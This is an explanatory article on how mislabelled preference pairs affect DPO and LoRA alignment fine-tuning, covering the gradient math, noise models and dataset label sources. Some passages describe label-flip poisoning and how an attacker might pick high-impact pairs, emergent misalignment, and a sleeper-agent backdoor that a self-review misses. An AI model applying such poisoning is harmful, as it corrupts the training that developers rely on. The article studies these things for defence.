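# How reliable labelled preference pairs are for alignment fine-tuning, and how they fail

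## Preference pairs, direct preference optimization and low-rank adapters

A large language model first learns to predict text that contains both good and bad advice. Alignment fine-tuning is a later, much shorter stage of training that moves the model's answers toward some standard of conduct, such as being helpful, honest and safe. Developers often convey that standard through comparisons. A person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same question, and training adjusts the model to favour the marked answers. In this setup, the training procedure has no other information about the standard, so it cannot check whether any of the comparisons are wrong.

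### What one label records

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, called completions, one labelled better than the other. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) gives an example from a set of financial questions. The user is 27, has just started a job, and owes about 11,000 dollars on a credit card at 22% interest. The employer offers a 6% match on a 401(k), the American workplace retirement account, meaning it adds its own money to what the employee pays in. The user asks where to start.

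One completion recommends contributing the 6% right away, because the match is an immediate 100% return, and then putting every spare dollar toward the card. The other recommends contributing nothing to the retirement account until the card is paid off, because a month's interest supposedly exceeds a year's match. That comparison is wrong by roughly a factor of ten, since the interest is about $200 a month and the match is several thousand dollars a year, but the advice still sounds competent. Puri and Prakash had a language model write both completions and matched them for length and hedging, so that a reader has to judge the substance.

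When a rater labels one of two answers as better, that answer becomes the chosen completion and the other becomes the rejected completion. Alignment datasets often call the two "aligned" and "misaligned". The label holds one bit of information, which is the order of the two answers. It doesn't record the size of the gap, the reason for it, or the standard the rater applied, and it would look the same if both answers were terrible. *Suan* (2026) describes a training procedure that swaps the two completions whenever the chosen one is unsafe and the rejected one is safe. This step is useful only because the answer labelled better is not always the safer one.

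### From labels to scores

To learn from many such bits, a training method needs a theory of how they arise. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It supposes that each completion $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, usually called its reward, and that the chance of one completion beating another depends only on the difference of their scores:

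$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two completions have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being labelled as preferred. The higher-scoring completion's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. There are serious objections to the assumption that human judgement follows this formula, but the formula turns labels into a quantity that a computer can optimise.

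Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each completion a score, so that its scores make the observed labels as probable as possible. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce completions that score well.

Preference training usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT trains a model to imitate given completions by raising the probability of each one, token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word). It uses no rejected completions.

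### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. The loss function of their method, DPO, follows from the Bradley–Terry model in a few lines of algebra.

Start with what the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF tries to achieve. Write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model being trained gives to completion $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The goal is a high average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model:

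$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the completions that the trained model produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is only accurate on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

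This problem has an exact solution. Gathering the reward and the penalty under one logarithm turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are the same, so the best model is $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each completion's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It sums over every possible completion to the prompt, so calculating it takes far too much computation to be practical.

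Now solve the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

A completion's reward is thus a log-ratio, which measures how much more probable the optimal model makes it than the reference model did, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry only uses differences between rewards, and both completions in a pair answer the same prompt. The troublesome $\beta\log Z(x)$ therefore appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. Put the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, ask which weights $\theta$ make the observed labels most probable, and the result is the DPO loss for a chosen completion $y_c$ and a rejected completion $y_r$:

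$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right].$$

Training averages this over the dataset. It needs no reward model and no sampling from the language model along the way.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO's exact solution exists only if the network can represent every possible distribution over completions. A real network has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are prompts and completions, so DPO finds the best fit among the rewards the network can express. The paper constructs a small case with three answers and one adjustable parameter. The best fit there swaps the top two answers, even with unlimited labels from a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model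 exactly. The case is artificial and its comparisons are very unevenly spread, but it shows that clean labels and a correct model of the rater do not guarantee the right ordering.

### The margin and beta

The margin $m$ is how much more the trained model favours the chosen completion over the rejected one than the reference model does, scaled by $\beta$. Before the first update the two models are identical, so $m=0$ and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. At a margin of 2, the loss is about 0.13. How strongly each pair affects the weight update depends on the margin it has already reached.

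Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen completion by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 15, the difference is 20 and the margin is 2. If the chosen completion's log-probability instead falls by 10 and the rejected one's falls by 30, the margin is again 2 and the loss is the same. The DPO loss depends only on this difference, so it doesn't require the chosen completion to become more likely.

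$\beta$ comes from the penalty in the original objective. With $\beta$ at 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, a difference of 4 is enough for that margin of 2, so the model can fit the same labels while staying closer to where it started. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) notes that the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-reward completion as $\beta$ goes to zero, and becomes the starting model as $\beta$ goes to infinity. A practitioner who distrusts the labels can therefore raise $\beta$ as a crude precaution, though this reduces the influence of good labels as well as bad ones.

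### Low-rank adapters

None of this settles which of the model's weights training may change. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA uses

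$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ is $d\times r$, $A$ is $r\times k$, and the rank $r$ is small. In practice a constant factor scales the product. Only $A$ and $B$ receive updates.

A square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, the two thin matrices have $8\times(4{,}096+4{,}096)=65{,}536$ entries between them, one for every 256 in the original. At rank 32, which Puri and Prakash used, they have 262,144, or one for every 64. Reductions on this scale explain the method's popularity. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, using rank 4 and adapters on only some of the matrices. The drawback is that the adapter's rank limits how each matrix can change. Hu and colleagues found that very low ranks were enough for the tasks they tried, but none of those tasks was preference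 training.

LoRA suits DPO because switching the adapter off restores the original model, which can then serve as the reference without a second copy in memory. Puri and Prakash obtain their reference model this way. Since $B$ starts at zero, the adapted model is identical to the original when training begins.

LoRA is only a way of storing the update. Hu and colleagues call it "agnostic to training objective", and the same pair of thin matrices can hold the result of SFT on chosen completions alone or of DPO on full pairs. The choice of objective matters a good deal. Puri and Prakash deliberately marked the harmful completion as chosen in 1,000 pairs and trained two models on them under each objective, with the same adapter settings. They then counted how often each model gave the harmful completion the higher average log-probability per token on 799 new pairs. With the financial data, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct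 rose from 24.8% to 56.1% under SFT and 71.2% under DPO, but Qwen3-8B rose from 22.5% to 47.4% under SFT and only 30.9% under DPO. These are mostly single runs, too few to rank the objectives, but they show that "fine-tuned with LoRA" omits most of what a reader would want to know, including whether the rejected completions were used at all.

### Four ways a label can mislead training

A model that behaves badly after this process may have learned from either a bad label or a good one. Four cases need separate treatment because a fix for one may not help with another.

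Training with DPO can make the preferred answer less likely even when the label is correct. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models with DPO on single prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. In one setting, the chosen answer was "No" and the rejected answer was "Never". For OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. The loss depends only on the gap between "No" and "Never", so training reduced it by widening that gap, even as probability moved to the opposite answer.

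A random flip is a pair whose chosen and rejected completions were swapped by chance, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button on the retirement question. Chowdhury and colleagues model this with a single flip rate, a probability below one half that is the same for every pair, whatever it contains. At a flip rate of 0.1, about 100 pairs in 1,000 are swapped. These flips add to the randomness already in the Bradley–Terry model, in which an honest rater sometimes chooses a slightly worse answer. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited the test portion of HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, and found that 142 of the 191 errors a single judge model had confirmed were swapped labels. The audit does not establish whether the swaps were random. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) attributes label noise to cognitive errors and social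 biases, and biases, unlike misclicks, tend to push labels in the same direction each time.

In a systematic label error, the labels consistently follow some feature other than the intended one, such as length or tone. Puri and Prakash ran into a mild version in their control data. They wanted pairs of sound medical answers that differed in politeness, with the politer one chosen, but the politer answers were also less specific across the set. In one pair, about afternoon headaches, the polite answer sympathises and suggests water and breaks. The rejected answer suggests much the same and also names two likely causes, caffeine withdrawal and eye strain. A model trained on these pairs can lower its loss by becoming either more courteous or vaguer, because the labels don't distinguish between the two. Collecting more pairs in the same way would only strengthen the pattern.

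Finally, labels can faithfully apply a wrong definition. A rater might be instructed that sound financial advice always clears high-interest debt before anything else. On the retirement question, that rater will consistently choose the answer that gives up the match, without being careless or distracted by length or tone. Puri and Prakash's reversed labels are the extreme form of this, since they mark the harmful answer as the better one. They also fine-tuned a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B on the reversed pairs. Before that training, the model scored the harmful answer higher in none of the 799 test pairs. Afterwards, it did so in more than 87% of them, including pairs about law, sport and home repairs, which the training data did not cover. A second rater checking the labels against the same instructions would find no errors.

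## How one label, right or wrong, changes the model

For each batch of preference pairs, the optimiser computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of weight change that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the model's weights a small step the opposite way. The DPO gradient has a simple form that explains much of what a wrong label does to a model.

### The gradient and its weight

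For a single pair the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin. Its slope with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{d}{dm}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big]=-\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)=-\sigma(-m).$$

The margin depends on the trainable weights $\theta$ only through the trained model's two log-probabilities. The reference model's terms are constants and drop out. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big].$$

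A step against this gradient pushes the model toward the chosen completion and, with equal weight, away from the rejected one. That weight, $\sigma(-m)$, is the Bradley–Terry probability of the opposite of the observed label under the model's implied rewards. Pairs that the model already orders as labelled therefore have little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate, plausibly because pairs it had already fitted continued to update it at full strength.

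Suppose training has brought the correctly labelled retirement question to a margin of 2, which gives it a weight of about 0.12. If the dataset also contains a copy of that pair with the labels swapped, the copy has a margin of −2 and a weight of about 0.88. Both copies involve the same two completions and the same model, so the bracket has the same size and the opposite sign. The swapped copy's gradient is therefore more than seven times as large as the correct one's. The exact ratio is $e^m$, where $m$ is the correct copy's margin, so it grows quickly as the model gets better at the question.

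| Margin on the correct label | Weight of the correct copy | Weight of the flipped copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 148 |

If a dataset contains 1,000 copies of the retirement pair and 100 of them are flipped, then at a margin of 2 the 900 correct copies have a combined weight of about 107 and the flipped copies about 88. The flipped tenth of the labels therefore cancels most of the effect of the rest. The two weights are equal at a margin of $\log 9$, about 2.2, where the model's implied probability for the correct label is 90%, the same as the share of correct labels. Real datasets rarely repeat a pair this way, but they contain many pairs that train similar preferences, and flipped labels among those pairs also offset correct ones.

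The weight does not depend on which answer the model favoured before training. Puri and Prakash's Llama model already favoured the sound financial answer in most test pairs, but DPO would still start each of those pairs at a weight of 0.5, whether its label was right or wrong. Flipped labels come to weigh more than correct ones only later, once the clean majority has raised the margins on similar questions.

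A correctly labelled pair can also get a large weight. If the model still gets the question wrong, a correct label can produce the same negative margin as a wrong label, and DPO then gives the two pairs the same weight. Losses that correct for random label flips, covered in a later section, change how strongly such pairs count.

### Why a flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount

The two weights in each row of the table add up to 1. Flipping a label removes a weight of $\sigma(-m)$ in one direction and adds a weight of $\sigma(m)$ in the other, so the total change in weight is 1 whatever the margin. The effect of the flip therefore depends on the state of the model only through the bracketed log-probability gradients.

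In a log-linear model, the bracket is constant as well. Such a model describes each completion by a fixed list of numerical features $\psi(x,y)$ and learns one coefficient per feature:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y')}}.$$

The denominator cancels, as $Z(x)$ did in the derivation of the DPO loss. What remains of the bracket is the feature difference $v=\psi(x,y_c)-\psi(x,y_r)$. Writing $g$ for the gradient of the correctly labelled pair, we get

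$$g=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,v,\qquad g_{\text{flip}}=\beta\,\sigma(m)\,v,\qquad g_{\text{flip}}-g=\beta v.$$

The shift $\beta v$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it is the same at every step of training. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) state this identity in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, credit it to earlier work on attacking DPO, and build a defence on it.

Anyone with the features can therefore calculate, before training, how much harm each flip could do. A flip changes more when the two completions are very different, and almost nothing when they are nearly identical, because $v$ is then close to zero. An attacker with a limited number of flips can look for pairs with large feature differences in the direction they want to push the model, while a tired rater's misclicks land on more or less any pair. One of Yang and colleagues' defences discards the pairs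 with the largest potential impact without trying to work out which labels are wrong, so it also discards correctly labelled pairs, some of which may be informative.

The log-linear case also shows how one label reaches questions it was never about. Take a step of size $\eta$ on pair $i$, and the margin of another pair $j$ changes by

$$\Delta m_j=\eta\,\beta^2\,\sigma(-m_i)\;v_i\cdot v_j.$$

The label on one pair raises the margin on another if their feature differences point in similar directions, and has no effect on it if the differences are perpendicular. Flipping the label on pair $i$ reverses the sign of its effect and replaces the weight with $\sigma(m_i)$. A flipped retirement pair would lower the margins on other questions about employer matches, and perhaps on any question where good advice means comparing two rates of return. Flipping the label on a pair that resembles nothing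 else in the dataset mostly affects that pair's own margin.

Real language models aren't log-linear. Their internal features change during training, so the shift caused by flipping a label changes too, and two pairs that were unrelated at the start may become related. Yang and colleagues prove their guarantees only for the log-linear case and describe their experiments with small nonlinear models as preliminary. The split of the weight into $\sigma(-m)$ and $\sigma(m)$ holds for any model.

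### What the rejected completion contributes

SFT on the chosen completions uses only the gradient of $-\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$, so it reinforces everything about the chosen answer, including its language, tone, layout and mention of a credit card. In DPO, the subtraction that defines $v$ cancels whatever the chosen and rejected answers have in common. For the retirement pair, $v$ contains mostly the advice about the match, since the two answers are alike in length and hedging. Pairs written less carefully leave other differences in $v$, and training acts on those as well.

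If a pair's label is flipped, SFT teaches the model to imitate the bad answer, while DPO does that and also makes the good answer less likely.

Training can lower the rejected completion's log-probability without limit, but it can raise the chosen completion's only to zero. If the reference model gives the chosen completion a log-probability of −30 and $\beta$ is 0.1, raising its probability to 1 adds only 3 to the margin, while lowering the rejected completion's probability can add any amount. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected completion can come to dominate the optimisation for this sort of reason.

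Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, come close to the opposite view. They conclude that the quality of the chosen completions matters most and that the quality of the rejected ones often matters little. Their argument starts from the distribution that minimises the DPO loss. Write $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ for the distributions from which the chosen and rejected completions come, and suppose that each pair draws from them independently. Then

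$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

This doesn't require the labels to follow Bradley–Terry. If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected completions come from the reference model itself, the formula reduces to $\pi_c$, so DPO would at best reproduce the chosen answers.

The denominator matters less than it might seem. If some kind of bad answer makes up 0.1% of the chosen completions, the ratio is tiny whether that kind of answer makes up 10% or 20% of the rejected ones, and the trained model will hardly ever produce it. Pan and colleagues report experiments that fit this. Changing the quality of the rejected completions had little effect when the chosen ones stayed the same, while better chosen completions consistently helped when the rejected ones stayed the same.

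These two positions conflict less than they appear to. Pan and colleagues ask how good the rejected answers need to be, assuming there are some. Their formula also describes an ideal optimum, and a network can behave unexpectedly before it gets there. For instance, they prove that a good answer absent from the data keeps its probability during training. That cannot hold for language models in general, because the same weights produce every completion. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the word "Yes" appeared in neither half of the pair and still gained probability. On either account, flipping a label does harm because it makes a bad answer the chosen one, and the quality of the chosen answer matters most.

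### Training a model against its own bad answers

The rejected completion is central to Kolář's *Emergent Alignment* (2026). The title refers to emergent misalignment, the finding that fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Kolář wanted to let a model learn a harmful coding task without becoming misaligned more broadly.

The design adds a second loss to the ordinary one:

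$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}.$$

The SFT term teaches the coding task. For the DPO term, a frozen copy of the model reviews the trained model's answers by asking itself whether they are ethical. An answer that fails the review becomes the rejected completion, and an ethical alternative, also generated, becomes the chosen one. No human or stronger model supplies labels. The experiments used Qwen3-4B with LoRA adapters. (The DPO loss in the paper lacks its leading minus sign. Taken literally, minimising it would train the model toward the rejected answers, so this is presumably a misprint.)

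At regular points in training, Kolář asked the model 24 benign questions, 100 times each, and a larger Qwen3 model scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. Over five runs, the final score averaged 91 with the combined loss and 85 with no countermeasure. The combined loss barely changed performance on the coding task and lengthened training by about 3%. The best of the four rival methods, which steers the model's internal activations, scored 90.

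Kolář calls the negative examples "a critical feature" and reports that attempts to steer the model with SFT alone, without any rejected answers, did not succeed. Kolář hypothesises that misaligned behaviour occupies a very small region of the possible weights, which is easy to avoid once a negative example has marked it. Kolář mentions the SFT failure only briefly, in the paper's discussion, and gives no figures for it. By contrast, Puri and Prakash's Qwen3-8B moved further under SFT than under DPO.

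The judge is a bigger problem. Kolář read the answers it had marked as mildly misaligned and found that many showed no misalignment by human standards. The judge had given 85 or 90 to answers it merely disagreed with, and those deductions of 10 to 15 points are larger than the six-point gap between the trained model and the untreated one. The scores alone therefore can't rule out that some of the gap comes from the model learning to agree with its judge, which belongs to the same family of models.

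The self-review can also miss bad behaviour that the model isn't currently showing. Kolář tested it on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave badly only when a trigger appears. Before the trigger appeared, the review found nothing wrong and the method left the hidden behaviour in place, because DPO can only train a model against a completion that a person or model has labelled as rejected. After the trigger appeared, the review caught the bad answers and corrected them.

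### Whether a low-rank adapter resists wrong labels

So far, the weights could move in any direction. LoRA restricts them, which might help if fitting a wrong label takes more capacity than learning the general pattern. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) turns this idea into a bound. A rank-$r$ change to a $d \times k$ matrix has $r(d+k-r)$ degrees of freedom. With more training examples than that, the adapter cannot fit some assignments of labels exactly. An adapter short of capacity should then learn the pattern that most examples share and miss many of the exceptions.

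The bound is less reassuring for alignment data because the datasets are small relative to the adapters. At rank 8, a square matrix with 4,096 rows has 65,472 degrees of freedom, and a typical adapter covers many such matrices. MultiPref, a public dataset of human comparisons, has 10,461 excluding ties, and Puri and Prakash trained on 1,000 pairs. The bound easily allows an adapter to fit every label in sets of that size, including the wrong ones. Steele also cautions that for classification the bound is a qualitative guide, not a tight limit.

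Small classifiers show the effect, whatever the bound implies. Steele trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, to sort news stories by topic after corrupting up to 60% of the labels at random. With clean labels, adapters of every rank from 2 to 64 fitted more than 99% of the training set. With many wrong labels, ranks 2 and 4 fell short of a perfect fit, while ranks 32 and 64 could approach it even at 40% noise. The loss fell on correctly labelled examples before it fell on corrupted ones, and a higher rank shortened the delay. At 30% noise, the best rank was about 8.

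The clearest comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning comes from an older paper, *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, in which Kim, Kim and Lee (2024) trained BERT models on five-way sentiment labels, 60% of them wrong. Accuracy over the last few passes through the data averaged 46.1% with LoRA and 35.5% with full fine-tuning. Peak accuracy was almost identical, at 48.2% and 47.9%. Full fine-tuning then lost accuracy by memorising the wrong labels, so stopping it at its peak would have given most of LoRA's benefit. On a second task, sorting customers' banking questions into 77 types, LoRA had the better peak as well, at 81.9% against 78.2%.

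Kim and colleagues found that the adapters' low capacity also let wrong labels interfere with learning from correct ones. LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning was less consistent when the errors followed a pattern. With 40% asymmetric noise, where wrong labels favour particular classes, LoRA peaked at 64.5% on the banking questions and full fine-tuning at 66.9%, although LoRA still held up better late in training.

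These error rates are extreme for deliberately constructed alignment pairs. For *DiverValue-Bench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a language model write aligned and misaligned answers for particular users, then had human raters check a sample without knowing which was which. The raters favoured the answer intended as misaligned in 3.24% of 6,383 decisive judgments. Results at 60% noise may be a poor guide to training at 3%.

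Studies of generative models mostly measure how much text the models memorise. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on data that included medical records, some of which appeared ten times. At rank 4 the model memorised practically none of them, and at rank 1,024 it memorised almost half of the duplicated ones. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that memorisation rises with rank but levels off at about rank 50. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), memory for new facts grew with rank but remained finite. These results fit the capacity argument, but a flipped preference takes much less capacity to store than a medical record, because the model only has to make one completion gain on another rather than reproduce many exact tokens.

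Comparisons between LoRA ranks are also easy to get wrong. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews evidence that the usual scaling factor shrinks an adapter's gradients as its rank grows, and that LoRA is more sensitive than full fine-tuning to the learning rate. A high-rank adapter that seems less affected by bad labels may have trained too slowly.

### What a small adapter can still learn

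An adapter's limited capacity restricts how many unrelated exceptions it can absorb, but doesn't protect against an error that repeats. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) created preference data in which simulated raters tended to favour answers signed with a woman's name. They used it to fully fine-tune a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and to train Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA. DPO raised the probability each model gave women's names from about one half to 0.96 for Qwen and 0.97 for Llama. The models differ in size and family, so this isn't a controlled test of the adapter, but it shows that a model trained with LoRA can still learn such a bias almost completely.

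At rank 1, the smallest possible, an adapter adds $ba^\top$ to a weight matrix, where $b$ and $a$ are single vectors. Whatever the input, the adapter can add only some multiple of $b$ to that layer's output. Turner and colleagues (2025) reported that one such adapter is nonetheless enough to cause emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) set out to reproduce that study in *An Emergent Mirage*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, once with a single rank-1 adapter and once with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. They asked eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and counted a coherent answer as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Both versions gave misaligned answers.

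Other findings were less robust. Further training on safe financial advice seemed to remove the misalignment within 40 examples, and retraining on the risky advice no longer restored it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Turner and colleagues had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the adapter's vectors, but this turn did not consistently track behaviour. These experiments show that a very small update can change a model's behaviour broadly. Because they used SFT on single answers, they don't show how readily DPO on mislabelled pairs would produce that update.

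An experiment to settle whether a low LoRA rank protects against wrong labels would flip a known share of preference pairs at random, train the same model with DPO at several ranks and with full fine-tuning, and tune the learning rate separately for each. No published version is easy to find. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) notes that earlier work on noisy labels typically studied classification and a single type of noise, and most of the evidence for LoRA's robustness has the same limits. A low rank is a reasonable precaution against scattered mistakes if training runs long enough for the model to memorise them. The evidence gives little reason to expect it to help when labels are wrong in the same way each time.

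## Where the labels come from and how often raters disagree

Who or what produced a dataset's labels largely determines whether its mistakes are scattered or repeat in the same direction. Developers pay people to compare completions, collect votes from users, ask another language model for scores, or deliberately write one of the two completions to be worse. Large collections mix these sources. TuluDPO, which the Allen Institute for AI assembled to train its Tulu 3 models, holds 272,898 pairs from more than seven older datasets. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, note that TuluDPO has no metadata for individual pairs, which makes it hard to analyse in detail.

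### Paid raters

For HH-RLHF, which Anthropic published in 2022, paid raters chatted with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness part, they picked the more helpful reply. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which the published data lists as rejected. Anthropic mostly let the raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

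PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, has separate preference labels for helpfulness and safety. The two labels can favor different completions. For example, clear instructions for getting into a locked car are more helpful than a refusal but may be less safe. Anyone who trains on this dataset has to pick one of the labels or combine them. If they use only the helpfulness label, the chosen completion in some pairs will be the unsafe one.

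Raters for Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset score each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. People who use the dataset then turn the scores into pairs, as Djuhera and colleagues did by comparing averages. They write that over 1,000 people scored each response, but with 10,681 prompts and two responses per prompt, that would mean more than 20 million sets of scores. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports three to five raters per pair, so the 1,000 is presumably the whole workforce. With only three to five raters, one person's score can decide which response has the higher average.

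Paid raters make mistakes because they are tired, hurried or don't know enough about the subject. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model hurried raters. When a rater pays attention, the label is a random draw from the whole population's opinions about that pair; otherwise it is a coin flip. If raters are careless on 20% of pairs that have an obvious better answer, about 10% of the labels will be wrong, because half the coin flips land on the better completion anyway. The model of random flips fits these errors well.

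Lack of expertise is harder to treat this way. On the retirement question, a rater who has never heard of an employer match may pick whichever answer sounds more prudent rather than choose at random, and may do the same on every similar question.

### Users' votes

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors enter a prompt, see two answers, and vote before learning which models wrote them. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) uses votes on Reddit comments. Earlier comments have more time to collect votes, so the higher-scoring comment counts as preferred only if it was posted after the other.

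Nobody trains these voters or tells them what a good answer is. Someone who asked a question because they needed the answer may know better than a paid rater what would have helped, but since they had to ask, they often can't tell whether the answer is correct. Votes therefore tend to favour qualities a reader can see without checking, such as length and formatting, and a later section covers how much. Votes also come without reasons, so a developer can't easily tell whether a strange vote was a joke or a considered opinion.

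### Judge models

UltraFeedback replaces the human rater with GPT-4. Its developers collected over 60,000 prompts, took four completions to each from a pool of 17 language models, and had GPT-4 score them for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A widely used version keeps two of the four, selected by score. The developers' rubric defines a good completion, and the labels depend on how GPT-4 applies it to each one.

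Automated labels are attractive mainly because they cost less than human ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, cite an estimate of $0.67 for one human preference label. Scoring a sample against an answer written by GPT-4o cost them about half a cent.

An AI judge can score a wrong answer above a correct one, as GPT-4 did in UltraFeedback. One prompt asks who sings "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the film *Overboard* and requests only a short answer. The correct answer is LaVern Baker. GPT-4 gave 2.75 to the one completion, out of four, that consists of just that name. It gave 3.25 to a completion that names Cher and then continues with an unrelated question about a poem, and 3.0 to another wrong answer that also goes off topic. If the LaVern Baker and Cher completions were made into a preference pair, the Cher completion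 would be labelled as chosen.

Djuhera and colleagues found pairs in UltraFeedback where the chosen and rejected completions have the same score, so the choice between them was arbitrary. That kind of error is random, but the Cher error may be systematic. If GPT-4 generally undervalues very short answers, it will make that mistake across the dataset, and asking it to score the answers again won't reveal the problem.

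### Pairs with a deliberate flaw

A developer can also make one completion worse on purpose, so the label is decided in advance and no one has to compare the two. Each of the more than 55,000 pairs in Code-Preference-Pairs contains a working program with explanatory comments and a version of the same program with planted bugs. Puri and Prakash's financial pairs were made the same way.

The human check of *DiverValue-Bench* suggested that labels made this way contain few accidental flips. The usual problem is that the two completions also differ in a way the developer didn't intend. The working programs in Code-Preference-Pairs have comments that explain the code, while the buggy ones don't mark their bugs. Djuhera and colleagues found that in some pairs both programs do the same thing and only the chosen one has extra comments, so a model can satisfy those labels by writing more comments.

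### How often raters agree

The agreement figures that researchers usually cite are several years old. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) collects two early ones. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four completions, so random choice would produce 25% agreement. Stiennon and colleagues used pairs of summaries and trained their raters with detailed instructions, regular feedback and direct contact with the researchers. For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues reported how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with the paid raters.

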